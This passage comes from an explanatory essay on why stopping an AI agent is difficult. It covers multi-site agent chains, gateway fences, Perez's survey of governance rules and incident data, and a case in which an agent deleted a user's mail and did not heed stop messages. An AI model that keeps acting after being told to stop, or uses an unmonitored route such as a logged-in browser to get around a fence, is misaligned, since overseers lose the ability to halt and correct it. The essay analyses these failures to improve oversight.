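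Halting one site leaves others running because an agent is a chain of separate programs, often on different firms' machines. If B asks the payment gateway to pay three invoices and the model provider then stops the model, the gateway will still pay all three because it already has the requests. If the company instead shuts down the server that runs B's program, other programs can still use the model, and the bank will still make any transfer it has already scheduled. Perez adds that the list omits channels through which agents communicate.

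Yue stopped the agent at the third site by ending its processes on the Mac mini, which worked because the program was running on one machine that she could reach. Withdrawing the agent's access to her mail account would have halted it at the second site, and she might have been able to do that from her phone. Neither step would have restored messages that the agent had already deleted.

Halting one site can be enough to prevent a particular kind of effect. If every payment must pass through the payment gateway, a fence there stops new payments while the model, the program and their servers continue to run. Zhu and Wang's first assumption is that effects must pass through a gateway in this way. But if B also has a browser logged in to the bank's website, it can pay without using the gateway. If the company knows about the browser, it can fix the specification by listing the bank's website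 as another gateway and fencing it too. If nobody knows about the browser, the authority can correctly count every receipt on its list while B continues to pay.

Confirming a halt across all six sites would require a barrier among several firms. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None provides for a halt at several sites at once. The European Union's AI Act sets out who must notify whom when a system presents a risk, but these duties don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

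Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop agentic systems and the legal authority to intervene in informational harms such as deepfakes. These figures cover only reported incidents, and they don't identify which of CALM's assumptions failed, which can rarely be determined from a short press report. Even in Yue's case, where the chat is public, only later changes to the software suggest why the stop messages failed.
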